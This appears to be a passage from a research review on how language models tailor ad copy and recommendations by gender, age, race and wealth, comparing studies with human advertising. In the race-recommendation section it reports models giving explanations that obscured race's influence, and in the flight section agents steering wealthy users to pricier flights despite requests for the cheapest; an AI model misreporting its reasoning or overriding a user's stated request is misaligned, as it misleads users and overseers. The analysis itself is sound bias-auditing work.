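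That doesn't mean GPT-4o differentiates less by gender than the eBay models did. Xu and colleagues had only 75 answers per gender, and those answers also varied by race. Their classifier could use the product names as well as the reasons, so its accuracy partly reflects what the model recommended. The prompt also asked for reasons specific to the group, so some difference was inevitable.

The paper is inconsistent about which words were typical of each gender. One table lists "shaver", "smartwatch" and "speaker" among the words typical of men, and none for women. The text instead lists six words for women, including "headphones" and "bottle", and none for men. Those six are the words that another table gives for white customers, so the text probably repeats the wrong list.

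The Advertising Research Foundation and the Marketing Science Institute (ARF, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, with 120 model-written requests for birthday gift ideas and 20 from real people. None stated the recipient's gender, but the model-written requests varied in how masculine or feminine their language was. GPT-5 used similar numbers of adjectives throughout, but it used "cozy" and "luxury" more often after feminine requests and "durable" more often after masculine ones.

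This resembles the contrast in the children's jeans, but the gifts themselves also differed. Feminine requests produced more home goods, and 21 of the 28 blankets GPT-5 suggested were the same "CozyChic" throw. "Cozy" may therefore reflect which products the model suggested more than how it described them. ARF also found that GPT-5 gave prices less often when a request was feminine only in style. It found no such difference when the language was explicitly gendered or when people had written the requests. The price result needs a larger test because each condition had only ten requests for each level of femininity.

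A difference between genders can reverse from one gift occasion to another. *Gender Bias in Large Language Model Brand Recommendations* covers 1,279 queries to three models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Christmas requests for female recipients produced 28% to 61% fewer brands than those for male recipients. For Valentine's Day, however, Google's Gemini 3 Flash named 8.8% more brands for women. The study did not examine wording, but its results are a reason to be careful about generalising from one kind of request.

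The seller's identity may matter as well as the customer's. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, asked ChatGPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to build 400 online shops for 20 invented sellers. The requests were identical except for the seller's name and age. Shops for women contained fewer files and less JavaScript, the code that makes a web page interactive (*p* = 0.007). If less code means fewer features for shoppers, a woman could get a less capable shop than a man who made the same request.

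## Whether the request or the model produces the difference

In the savings and climate audits, the prompts asked for a message aimed at a named audience. On eBay nobody asked for tailored copy, but the listing named a department, and Kelly and colleagues could still tell the boys' copy for a pair of jeans from the girls' copy. A request for tailoring therefore can't fully explain the difference. The model doesn't fully explain it either, because the eBay models almost never added a gender when the listing named none.

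### Five candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is that models learn from gendered and age-coded advertising. Their training text includes many advertisements, product pages and reviews. If "gentle" appears more often near "for her" than near "for him", a model learns to give "gentle" a higher probability when a prompt mentions women. The same would happen with "peace of mind" and older people. *Algorithms propagate gender bias in the marketplace with consumers cooperation* (Rathee, Banker and colleagues, 2023) showed that algorithms trained on billions of online documents associated unflattering consumer traits, such as being an impulsive investor, more with women than with men. If training text is the main cause, models from different companies should make similar associations, because they learn from much of the same material. Weak clues about a reader should also have some effect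 on the wording.

Another possibility is that naming a group works as an instruction. People rarely mention facts irrelevant to what they want, so a florist who hears that the flowers are for a man will assume this matters. A model trained on human writing has probably learned to make the same assumption. On this account, the difference should be largest when the user asks for tailoring, smaller when the user mentions the group incidentally, and absent when the user doesn't mention it.

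Developers also tune models after the initial training. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. Tuning should widen the differences between groups if raters like answers that feel personal, and narrow them if raters mark down clichés. Comparing the same model before and after tuning would show which happens.

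Extra context could matter too, because a prompt that mentions family, health or a hometown draws on more of a model's associations than one that contains only "women" and "savings account". Islam's climate audit leaves open whether context widens or narrows the gaps.

Finally, a model may infer a trait that nobody stated and keep some internal representation of it, meaning a pattern in the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing the answer. Simple probability suggests how large the resulting difference should be. Suppose a model uses "gentle" in 40% of advertisements for women and 10% of those for men, and a clue such as a purchase makes it 70% likely that the reader is a woman. If the clue affects the wording only through gender, the rate should be

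0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%.

An equally strong clue that the reader is a man gives 19%, so the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 12. In general, a clue that makes the probability of one gender *q* should produce 2*q* − 1 times the gap that a stated gender produces. A language model need not follow this rule, but it is a reasonable benchmark. A model that tailors its text as strongly to a 70% guess as to a stated fact is overconfident.

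### Adding one sentence about the reader

Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested how much stating a user's gender or age group changes a model's recommendations. They took up to 600 users from each of two public datasets, one of film ratings and one of music listening, and gave three models 25 items that each user had liked. One version of the prompt added a sentence such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Other versions gave an age group, or both gender and age group. The prompt did not ask the model to use this information. Gan and Dong also reworded the original instruction in three ways without mentioning identity, to see how much the wording alone changed the list.

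Harmless rewording changed the lists a lot. Drift is 0 for two identical lists and rises as they diverge, with changes near the top counting most. For film recommendations from GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, harmless rewording produced a drift of 0.495 and the identity sentence a drift of 0.571. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, rewording changed the lists 87% to 96% as much as the identity sentence did. Someone who compared only the lists with and without the identity sentence would have attributed the change to gender and age, when it was mostly ordinary instability.

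The direction of the change is better evidence of an effect. In all six combinations, the identity sentence moved the lists towards items that were especially popular with the named group. The average shift was between 0.055 and 0.068, on a scale where the group's most popular item scores 1. The shift was small but consistent, and appeared in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Qwen3-8B as well as GPT-5.6 Terra. Gan and Dong give this figure only for the identity sentences, so readers can't check whether rewording produces a similar shift. An irrelevant extra sentence, such as one about the user's account number, would also have been a closer control than a reworded instruction.

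The result fits both learned associations and the idea that the model treats the mention of a group as an instruction. But I would expect a sensible human adviser to give the sentence about gender very little weight, because 25 films a person liked are a far better guide to her taste than her gender is.

In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) tried to separate what a group can afford from the tastes a model associates with it. They asked five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose 10 restaurants from a fixed list of 100 real ones for invented users. The users varied in income, age, sex and whether they lived nearby. Restaurants chosen for the highest income group cost more than twice as much per transaction as those chosen for the lowest. The models also chose slightly cheaper restaurants for women than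 for men.

Chen and colleagues then gave every user the same budget, set high enough that it rarely ruled anything out. If the differences had come only from assumptions about what users could spend, they should have disappeared. Eight of the 13 statistically significant differences remained. The richest users still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per transaction than those for the poorest, and the oldest got restaurants that cost $12.10 more than those for the youngest.

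Chen and colleagues call the remaining differences bias, which I think goes a little too far. Two people with the same dinner budget may still want different dinners, and a cheaper restaurant is an unsurprising choice for the youngest group, who were children under 18. The test shows that the models assume preferences that aren't in the prompt, and that supplying one missing fact removes only some of the differences.

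### Which advertisements suit which searches

Advertising platforms also use language models to judge whether an advertisement suits a search. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, studied this at Microsoft with searches such as "Jobs for female" and "Jobs for male". They used the same advertisement each time and changed only the group named in the search. The table shows relevance scores from a version of Qwen-7B that Microsoft had trained on 700,000 labelled examples. A higher score means the model rated the advertisement a better match.

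| Group named in the search | Engineering jobs | Comparison job |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 0.270 | 0.871 (nursing) |
| Women | 0.369 | 0.862 (nursing) |
| Males | 0.867 | 0.246 (nursing) |
| Young adults | 0.373 | 0.944 (waiting tables) |
| People aged 22 to 35 | 0.893 | 0.933 (waiting tables) |
| Middle-aged or older adults | 0.106 | 0.658 (waiting tables) |

The gender gap remains when the wording changes. Replacing "females" with "women" raises the engineering score by about 0.10, but the score for men is still 0.50 higher. The age result depends on the wording. "Young adults" and "people aged 22 to 35" describe much the same people, yet their engineering scores differ by 0.52, nearly twice the gap between young adults and middle-aged or older ones. An auditor who tried only "young adults" would have reported that the model gives engineering low scores for young people, and would have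 reported the opposite after trying only "people aged 22 to 35". The second phrase may raise scores in general, since it scored higher than "young adults" for five of the six advertisements Wang and colleagues tested, including luxury houses (0.833 against 0.485).

Each score is only a single prediction, and Wang and colleagues shifted the scores by undisclosed constants to protect commercial information. A score of 0.373 is therefore not the model's actual estimate, and the difference between two scores is meaningful only if both received the same shift.

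GPT-4o made the same association between gender and occupation. It rated each pair as good, fair or bad, and repeated this ten times. It rated the engineering advertisement bad seven times for women and never for men, and the nursing advertisement bad all ten times for men and never for women. Wang and colleagues altered these counts slightly for confidentiality and chose cases with large differences, so the counts can't be taken as typical. GPT-4o rated both loan advertisements as better matches for men, while Qwen gave women slightly higher scores.

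The two job searches have exactly the same form. A model that applied "jobs for women" literally might mark down any advertisement that isn't aimed at women, but it would then have to treat nursing and engineering alike. The request can explain why the word "women" has an effect at all, but the difference between a negative effect for engineering and a positive one for nursing has to come from associations the model has learned.

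Those associations could come from the original training text or from later tuning. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that tuning can create a preference, though for companies, not people. Their model favoured a well-known retailer. Removing some of the retailer's training examples labelled "good" or "fair" reduced its advantage, while removing its examples at random did not. A similar experiment with searches that mention women could help show whether tuning produces those associations too.

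There is less evidence on tuning for human preferences. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) added a persona, such as a female user, to the input of reward models. The persona had almost no significant effect on which opinions the models favoured. It had small effects (0.064 to 0.148) on how often they preferred stereotyped answers, and whether it increased or reduced this depended on the model. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) concludes that alignment training, which includes this kind of tuning, doesn't stop brand recommendations from changing with the user's persona. Neither paper shows whether tuning makes the differences larger or smaller.

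### Clues instead of labels

If differences came only from the request, they should disappear when the user never mentions belonging to a group. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with race, using about 120,000 generated requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations. In some, the user stated their race, for example "keep in mind, I am Black". In others, the user only mentioned an activity or organisation associated with a racial group, or wrote in a dialect associated with one. Baseline requests gave no sign of race.

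Stated race had the largest effect. The models recommended places where people of the user's race made up a larger share of the population, as expected if they treated the statement as a request. Mentioning an activity associated with a race had a smaller but consistently significant effect. Dialect had a minimal effect on the places recommended, often too small to detect statistically. This ordering suggests that the request matters a great deal but is not the only cause.

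The experiment probably shows how the models respond to strong clues, because Kantharuban and colleagues chose the activities and dialect features by asking the same models to list things associated with each race. An ordinary request may contain weaker clues or none.

Dialect had a clearer effect on the models' descriptions of the places, which are closer to advertising copy. Although the users all gave the same transport constraints, the models stressed buses and the subway to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and car access to Asian users. A model can therefore recommend much the same options to two people but pitch them differently, and an audit of the options alone would miss this.

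When Kantharuban and colleagues asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations, the answers obscured its influence, so an advertiser can't rely on a model's explanation of why it wrote what it did.

They also found that when users gave no sign of their race, the recommendations resembled those white users received. Leaving the audience out of a request may therefore remove stereotypes about other groups but still produce text that suits one group best.

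Clues in the style of a request are harder to interpret, because style can change what the person is asking for. In the first phase of its gift study, ARF (2026) had GPT-5 write 600 requests for birthday gift ideas. For half, the instructions set levels of traits such as hedging, politeness and warmth without mentioning gender, and for the other half they specified how masculine or feminine the request should be. The trait instructions changed the length and tone of the requests more than the gender instructions did, which is unsurprising because ARF had told the model to vary those things.

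In the second phase, GPT-5 used "cozy" more often after feminine requests. It may only have been repeating the customer's own word, because the most feminine sample request asks for a "chic, cozy, and thoughtful" list. One masculine sample ends with "No commentary", while a feminine one asks for a warm note about each gift, so giving both the same answer would mean ignoring at least one customer's instructions. To test for an association with gender, the requests should differ in style but ask for the same things.

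Names are another common clue, and auditors can swap them easily. But a name can suggest ethnicity, age and social class as well as gender, so auditors usually need many names per group to isolate one trait. The closest example to advertising is Entezami and Endres's online shops, which had less code when the seller had a woman's name.

*Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) found that including a name changed which claimants GPT-4o favoured. It awarded claimants with no specified gender between $128 and $288 more when the claim included a name, but favoured non-binary claimants without one. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no gender gaps in any condition. A model that decides claims evenly may still write gendered advertisements, because the facts of a claim should settle the amount, whereas the model has to choose what to emphasise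 in an advertisement.

### Guessing the reader's gender from purchases

Many advertisers haven't been told a customer's gender but know what the customer has bought. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) gave five models the purchase histories of 3,449 American Amazon customers who were the only users of their accounts, with an average of 272 items each. The models guessed whether each buyer was male or female with F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.70. The F1 score combines two kinds of accuracy, and random guessing would score about 0.5, so the models were right for roughly seven buyers in ten.

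The models relied heavily on familiar associations. Google's Gemma 3 associated computer hardware and steering wheels with men, and bras, skin serum and dinnerware with women. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the F1 score by only 0.008 on average, although they then declined to answer in 2% to 7% of cases. In one example, Gemma first took a customer's pants as a sign that she was a woman. After the instruction, it correctly guessed that the customer was a man, but its reasoning was just as stereotyped, because it cited the large number of pants compared with skirts.

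Guesses of this quality are a poor basis for tailored copy. Suppose a description fits 60% of women and 30% of men, half of the customers are women, and the model identifies 70% of each gender correctly. Among the customers it takes for women, the description fits

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%.

A description that suited a clear majority of women now suits only about half the people who see it. A company would usually do better to use the purchases directly, because someone who has bought three bicycle lamps probably cares about cycling at night, whatever their gender.

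### What models represent about their users

Luca and colleagues asked the models for a guess, but it is harder to establish whether models make such guesses when nobody asks. Researchers usually look for them with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to show people what a chatbot appeared to assume about them. In tests on generated conversations, the probes identified the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. They did less well in the user study, where accuracy rose steadily over the conversation for men but improved little for women, whose gender and education the system often got wrong.

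A probe's high accuracy alone doesn't show that the chatbot has a model of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the surface wording of the same kind of conversations, without using a language model. It identified age with 98% accuracy, gender with 92%, education with 97% and socioeconomic status with 96%. The probes were hardly more accurate. A probe can therefore succeed by picking up obvious clues in the conversation, even if the chatbot never combines them into a belief about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the published accuracies can't establish that chatbots have such beliefs, but leaves open whether they do.

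Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided part of this problem. They trained their probes only on introductions that stated an attribute, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", or stated none. They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never mentioned a group but asked about stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The training introductions mentioned no hobbies, so if a probe classified the user as a woman after a conversation about clothing design, the link between the hobby and women probably came from the language model.

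This happened for many groups, though the strength of the effect varied. After stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Stereotypical topics could even override the user's stated gender. When the two clashed, the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

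When the simulated users asked what group they belonged to, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Requests for stories or advice were more revealing for some groups and models. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote one user a story about a cultural festival with Korean street food and K-pop.

An advertising tool may still not work this way. Before reading the internal numbers, Neplenbroek and colleagues inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. This could prompt a guess that the model might not make while writing about a savings account. The conversations also contained six rounds of stereotypical topics, a much stronger signal than one purchase.

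They did find that the representation affects what a model writes. Shifting the internal numbers towards the user's stated group made the answers mention that group more often. This method isn't a reliable remedy for users who had stated nothing, because shifting the numbers towards "no information" made some answers mention the stereotyped group more often. This suggests that whatever the models represent about an unknown user can't simply be turned off.

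All three models were small and from 2024. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of research to 13 attributes and includes the newer Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. These are also small, partly because outside researchers can't inspect the internals of the large commercial models that most advertisers use.

### Richer and poorer users

Tests of price steering most clearly separate what a user requests from what a model infers, because the user can state a goal that conflicts with the inference. In tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, agents recommended more expensive flights to wealthier users. Even when users asked for the cheapest option, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The users' request cannot explain that $208 gap. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A price limit in dollars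 nearly eliminated it in most of the capable models, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The experiment also varied whether the agents could consult a profile to learn about a user's wealth or had to read the user's emails, some of which were about money. The table shows the gap in recommended flight prices between wealthy and poorer users.

| What the agent could read | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
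|---|---|---|
| Subject lines only | Near zero | Near zero |
| Two emails | $248 | $175 |
| The full inbox | $59 | $91 |
| The user's profile | $198 | $177 |

When the models saw only the subject lines of the user's emails, none of the 13 had a gap that differed significantly from zero. When they saw the full inbox, the gap averaged about a third of its size with the profile, which described the user's finances directly. Much of the gap therefore depended on that description, but a substantial part remained when the models had only the full inbox.

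The table also shows that more context does not always widen gaps. For both models, two emails produced a much larger gap than the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent limited to two emails tends to open the ones about money, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read both financial emails first in 97% of trials. In a full inbox, the other messages may weaken the effect of the financial ones. The gap seems to depend on the share of the context that concerns the trait, not on the total amount of context. An advertiser who adds the product's price and features to a prompt may get smaller differences than one who adds another paragraph about the customer.

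Hiding one attribute doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers blocked employment information, the insurance gap for Claude Opus 4.8 grew slightly, from $284 to $317 a month, because the agent could still see the user's finances. Models also don't always act on a trait they find. GPT-5-nano read the financial information but barely changed its recommendations. Detecting a user's income inside a model with a probe therefore wouldn't prove that the model uses it.

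Models from different companies recommended similarly priced products to the same user profiles, with correlations between the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models ranging from 0.74 to 0.95. This is consistent with the models having learned the same associations from shared training text, but they might also have simply inferred what each user could afford. Models agree much less on particular products. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Model Brand Recommendations*, the overlap between the brands that different models suggested ranged from none to 68%.

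Stated wealth can have an even larger effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended a sponsored product. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may show a smaller effect.

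An assumption about money can also remove options that a poorer person could afford. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), a Mistral model recommended universities with reputation scores 41% lower to users described as "low-class" than to users described as "high-class". Many prestigious universities offer scholarships, so a university's reputation is a poor guide to what a particular student would pay. A model writing savings advertisements could make a similar mistake by leaving out a high-interest account because the reader's income is low, even if the account has no minimum deposit.

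### Marital status

None of these experiments isolates marital status. The closest evidence comes from gift recommendations for a husband, wife or partner. According to Home of Direct Commerce's *Gender-specific words cause brands to vanish in AI recommendations*, Amazon's Kindle appeared in every set of suggestions for a wife and in none for a husband. Both recipients are married, so this is a difference of gender. A later round of the research added boyfriends and girlfriends, which would allow comparing wives with girlfriends, but the published summary reports differences by gender. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because girlfriends are younger than wives on average and a model may respond to age.

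An auditor could test whether the request or the model produces the difference by using three kinds of prompt about savings products: one that asks for a slogan for divorced people, one that mentions the customer's divorce in passing, and one that hints at it only through a change of surname and address. If "fresh start" appeared mainly in response to the first, the request would be the main cause. If it appeared just as often in response to the third, the model would be inferring a divorce, which many customers would find intrusive and which would often be wrong.

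### How much remains when no group is named

We can't attribute one percentage of the difference in wording to the request and the rest to the model, because the effect of each depends on the other. A prompt that names women can lead the model to adapt text it might otherwise leave unchanged, and the model's associations with women determine whether the adapted ad mentions a school run or a better-fitting saddle.

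When the input doesn't name the group and contains few clues to it, little of the difference seems to remain, as the eBay descriptions and the agents that saw only subject lines suggest. When the clues are strong, a noticeable part remains. For flight prices, it was about a third when agents had the whole inbox. When they had only two emails, the gap was almost as large as with the profile for Gemini 2.5 Flash ($175 against $177) and larger than with the profile for Claude Opus 4.8. Results for race are similar, with a smaller effect for implied identity than for stated identity.

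In some settings, adding a demographic label hardly matters because the rest of the input already carries the information. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tested how models choose which social media posts to recommend, using three providers and 90 combinations of model, prompt style and context. The recommendations gave some demographic groups more visibility than others even when the models weren't told who wrote the posts. Revealing the writers' demographics changed little once the models had the text and platform information. The study covered people who write posts, not customers, but a company with years of purchase records could face the same problem, because deleting the gender field would leave most of the information a model needs to guess a customer's gender.

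I would therefore attribute the difference mostly to the request when an advertiser asks for copy "for women" without other information, and much more to the model when it has a detailed customer record and nobody has asked it to consider gender. It is uncertain how well this applies to advertisements written by current models, because the tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.8 and other 2026 models measured films, restaurants and prices. A direct test would ask one of these models to advertise the same product with the audience stated, implied or missing, and with instructions either to tailor the text or to ignore who the reader is. It would need repeated runs and several wordings for each group, since a model may write differently for "young adults" and "people aged 22 to 35", and that could be mistaken for a difference between generations.

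## Whether generated copy is more stereotyped than human copy or than the facts

A model that writes differently for women and men may be doing what a human copywriter would do. It may also be responding to a real difference in what the two groups want. Suppose it mentions safety in 60% of its bicycle advertisements for women and 20% of those for men. If copywriters mention it at the same rates, the model matches human advertising. But if 45% of women and 35% of men put safety first when choosing a bicycle, the model and the copywriters have both turned a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 40.

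### Three comparisons

To compare generated copy with human copy, an auditor needs texts written from the same brief, for the same product and audience, and has to score them all the same way. Published advertisements are a poor match for raw model output because an editor or client may have removed the worst lines. Recent ones are also hard to use because the copywriters may have used a language model.

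To compare generated copy with the facts, the auditor needs surveys or purchase records that show what members of each group want. The auditor also has to define a match, because an advertiser with room for one line could reasonably choose the most popular benefit every time instead of mentioning each benefit in proportion to demand.

Comparing human copy with the facts helps to show where an exaggeration comes from. If human advertising already exaggerates the difference between women and men, a model could learn the exaggeration from it without adding any of its own.

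### Amazon listings from before ChatGPT

In *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products*, Pessach and Poblete (2024) analysed about 8.9 million Amazon products whose titles mentioned one gender or used inclusive terms such as "unisex" or "kids". The data are from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, so people probably wrote most of the text.

Of these products, 48% were for women or girls, 25% were for men or boys and 27% were inclusive. For children's products, the shares were 45%, 19% and 36%. The printed shares for adults are 51%, 31% and 28%, which add up to 110%. The overall figures would fit if the last share were 18%. The sample leaves out products that mention no gender, which are the vast majority on Amazon.

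The language was often stereotypical. Words such as "princess", "unicorn" and "purse" were typical of girls' products, while "dinosaur", "construction" and "superhero" were typical of boys'. The leading skills in girls' toys included compassion, listening and empathy, while those in boys' toys included critical thinking and problem solving. Among adult products, nurses came up about 15 times as often in women's as in men's, and carpenters about 30 times as often in men's as in women's. Contrary to stereotype, doctors and accountants also came up more often in women's products.

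This baseline can't show how people describe the same item for different groups, because the items themselves differ, as a princess dress and a toy truck do. Kelly and colleagues had the eBay models describe identical jeans for boys and for girls. To find out whether people would also call the boys' pair tough and the girls' pair flattering, someone would have to ask them to describe both.

Pessach and Poblete showed that a program can learn these associations from product text alone. They trained word embeddings on the children's toy listings and applied the Word Embedding Association Test. A score near zero on this test means little bias. The average score was 1.17 for embeddings trained on all the listings and 0.60 for those trained on only the inclusive ones. These embeddings are much simpler than a modern language model, but the result supports the idea that gendered retail copy is one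 source of gendered output.

Smaller studies of toy marketing had similar results. Pessach and Poblete cite an analysis of about 600 toys on the Disney store's website, where dolls, cosmetics and domestic toys were typical for girls, and weapons, building toys and small vehicles for boys. A study of 87 advertisements that the toy maker Mattel posted on Facebook in 2019 found a similar pattern.

### How money articles address women and men

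The closest human-written comparison for the savings slogans comes from a study of 300 articles about money in outlets aimed at women or men. A research agency did the study for the British bank Starling, which published the results in *#MAKEMONEYEQUAL campaign urges change to the way we talk to women* (2018).

According to Starling Bank, 65% of the articles for women portrayed them as excessive spenders, nearly 90% focused on small ways to save, and 71% encouraged them to look for vouchers and bargains. Of the articles for men, 70% presented making money as a masculine ideal, and half used fear to prompt action such as investing. The bank's campaign booklet contrasts "make money", "score" and "luxury" in material for men with "saving pennies" and "help" in material for women.

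GPT-4o's financial advice in Mahajan's study had a similar slant, promoting cautious saving more to women and investment more to men. That fits the idea that models repeat human financial writing, although Mahajan's customers were Indian and the articles were for British readers.

The Starling figures are less useful for measuring a gap. The bank reports how many articles for women recommended vouchers, for example, but not how many articles for men did. If 60% of the articles for men also recommended them, the difference would be small. The texts were articles, not advertisements, and the bank commissioned the study for a campaign about unequal treatment. The study is reasonable evidence that people wrote about money in stereotyped ways before language models did, but we can't tell from its percentages whether a model's slogans are more stereotyped than human copy.

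Pictures of people with money had a similar slant. Starling Bank's *#MAKEMONEYEQUAL campaign urges change to the way women are pictured with money* (2021) describes a study with Brunel University of 600 popular photographs from three image libraries, in which women were more likely to appear with pennies and piggy banks, and men with banknotes. Finextra's *Starling campaign urges change to the way women are pictured with money* adds that 29% of the results for "women and money" showed young models, against 7% for "men and money". Grey or white hair appeared on 1% of the women and 5% of the men, although 18% of the British population was over 65.

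None of these studies compares how people write for married, single and divorced customers, or for richer and poorer ones. The nearest figure is the 47% of Starling's articles for women that dealt with shared finances, such as joint expenses or reliance on a partner or parents. A single woman who supports herself would have little use for many of those articles.

### How much the groups really differ

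Some groups differ in financial need almost by definition. A 60-year-old has less time to save for retirement than a 25-year-old. A household on $20,000 a year has less to put aside than one on $200,000, and a divorced person usually can't rely on a partner's wages. But these facts don't show how many people in each group would prefer a cash bonus to a higher interest rate, or would like a bank to mention their divorce. The savings audit collected no data on these preferences, so it can't show whether the slogans suit real savers.

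Women and men also differ in how long their savings need to last. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, note that American women have outlived men since the 1960s, by as much as 8 years. An advertisement that tells women to plan for a longer retirement therefore has a factual basis.

Even so, women's and men's lifespans overlap a great deal. Suppose women live 5 years longer on average, and lifespans for each sex follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. A randomly chosen woman would then outlive a randomly chosen man only about 59% of the time.

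Shopping records also show both real differences and overlap. In the Amazon purchases that Luca and colleagues studied, women had about 5 times the odds of men of having bought a bra, and men had about 3.4 times the odds of women of having bought a speaker. Each was among the ten categories most skewed toward that gender. If 46% of men and 20% of women had bought a product, the odds ratio would be about 3.4, and an advertiser who wrote only for men would miss nearly a third of the buyers.

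Some of the other lopsided categories are surprising. Women had nearly 10 times men's odds of having bought a vehicle lift kit, which raises a car's body, and about 6 times men's odds of having bought a DVD player. All five models associated both products with men. Luca and colleagues take this as a clear mismatch between stereotypes and behaviour, but some of these results may be chance. A category needed only 33 entries to qualify, and a few frequent customers could produce that many. With only ten buyers, nine of them women, the odds ratio would be above 8.

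### How a small difference becomes a rule

Suppose 10% of women and 5% of men want a savings account mainly to pay for a career break, and a copywriter who notices this mentions career breaks in every message for women and in none for men. The copywriter has turned a difference of 5 percentage points among people into a difference of 100 points in the copy. Women are twice as likely to have this goal, but the message is irrelevant to 90% of them, and the 5% of men who share the goal don't receive it.

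It is easy to make this mistake by confusing two proportions. If there are equal numbers of women and men, two thirds of the people saving for a career break are women, but that doesn't mean two thirds of women are saving for one.

Another measure of the exaggeration is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in a trait that people's group explains. It ranges from 0, if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict the trait, to 1, if it predicts the trait exactly. In the career break example, gender explains about 0.9% of the variation among people but 100% of the variation in the messages.

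Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, draw on psychology to explain why people choose traits like this. A trait *a* seems representative of a group *X* if it is much more common there than in a comparison group *Y*, which they measure as

*P*(*a* | *X*) / *P*(*a* | *Y*).

In their example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% worldwide. Red hair is more than five times as common among people of Irish descent, so it seems typically Irish even though about 90% of them don't have it.

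The same reasoning can produce bad advertisements. If 60% of both women and men care most about the interest rate, that benefit has a ratio of 1, while career breaks have a ratio of 2. A writer who wants the copy to sound tailored will choose career breaks and appeal to 10% of the women instead of 60%.

Jeoung and colleagues also use a formula for how far a belief exaggerates a real difference:

believed average for *X* = (1 + γ) × real average for *X* − γ × real average for *Y*.

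If γ is 0, the belief is accurate. In the career break example, the believed share of women is 10% + γ × 5%, so a γ of 1 raises it to 15%. The copywriter would need a γ of 18 to write as though every woman were saving for a career break.

### Tests of whether models exaggerate

Jeoung and colleagues used an American election survey to test whether language models exaggerate more than people do. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on scales for issues such as health insurance and defence spending, and respondents had also placed the two parties. The researchers asked the models to place the parties too. The models' answers were further from the average of supporters' own positions than the respondents' guesses were.

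A party's platform may be more extreme than its average supporter's views, so part of the apparent exaggeration could be accurate. But the human respondents answered the same question about the parties, which makes the comparison between models and people fairer. The evidence is still only about politics, where people constantly discuss differences between groups in public.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested a use closer to marketing. Companies sometimes ask a language model to answer survey questions as an imagined customer, which is cheaper than asking people. The researchers gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real respondents to an American survey and to one covering 63 countries, then compared the models' answers with the respondents'.

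The models greatly exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. In Sonnet's answers, the typical gap between the most and least extreme groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the American survey and 2.5 times the real gap in the international one. Real opinions about whether people should provide for themselves differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, while the model's answers differed by 74 points.

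Small samples may account for some of the milder results. The researchers estimated real opinions from very large datasets but simulated only about 100 people per question. With 100 people in seven political groups, the groups would explain about 6% of the variation by chance even if politics had no effect. The median excess in the American survey was roughly 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and type of prompt, so chance could produce a good part of that, but not a figure of 67% or a gap of 74 points.

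The type of prompt also affects how much a model exaggerates differences between groups. In one version, the model had to give the single answer that the person would choose. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the best guess is "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second, so even a perfectly informed model would turn a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. Chen and colleagues also found exaggerated differences when models gave a probability for every answer, so forced choice isn't the whole explanation. Forced choice may still matter in advertising, because a slogan usually has room for only one idea.

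Sonnet, the more capable model, exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys. An advertiser who used either model to decide which customers to target would often choose badly, since Sonnet identified the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American cases and 72% of the international ones.

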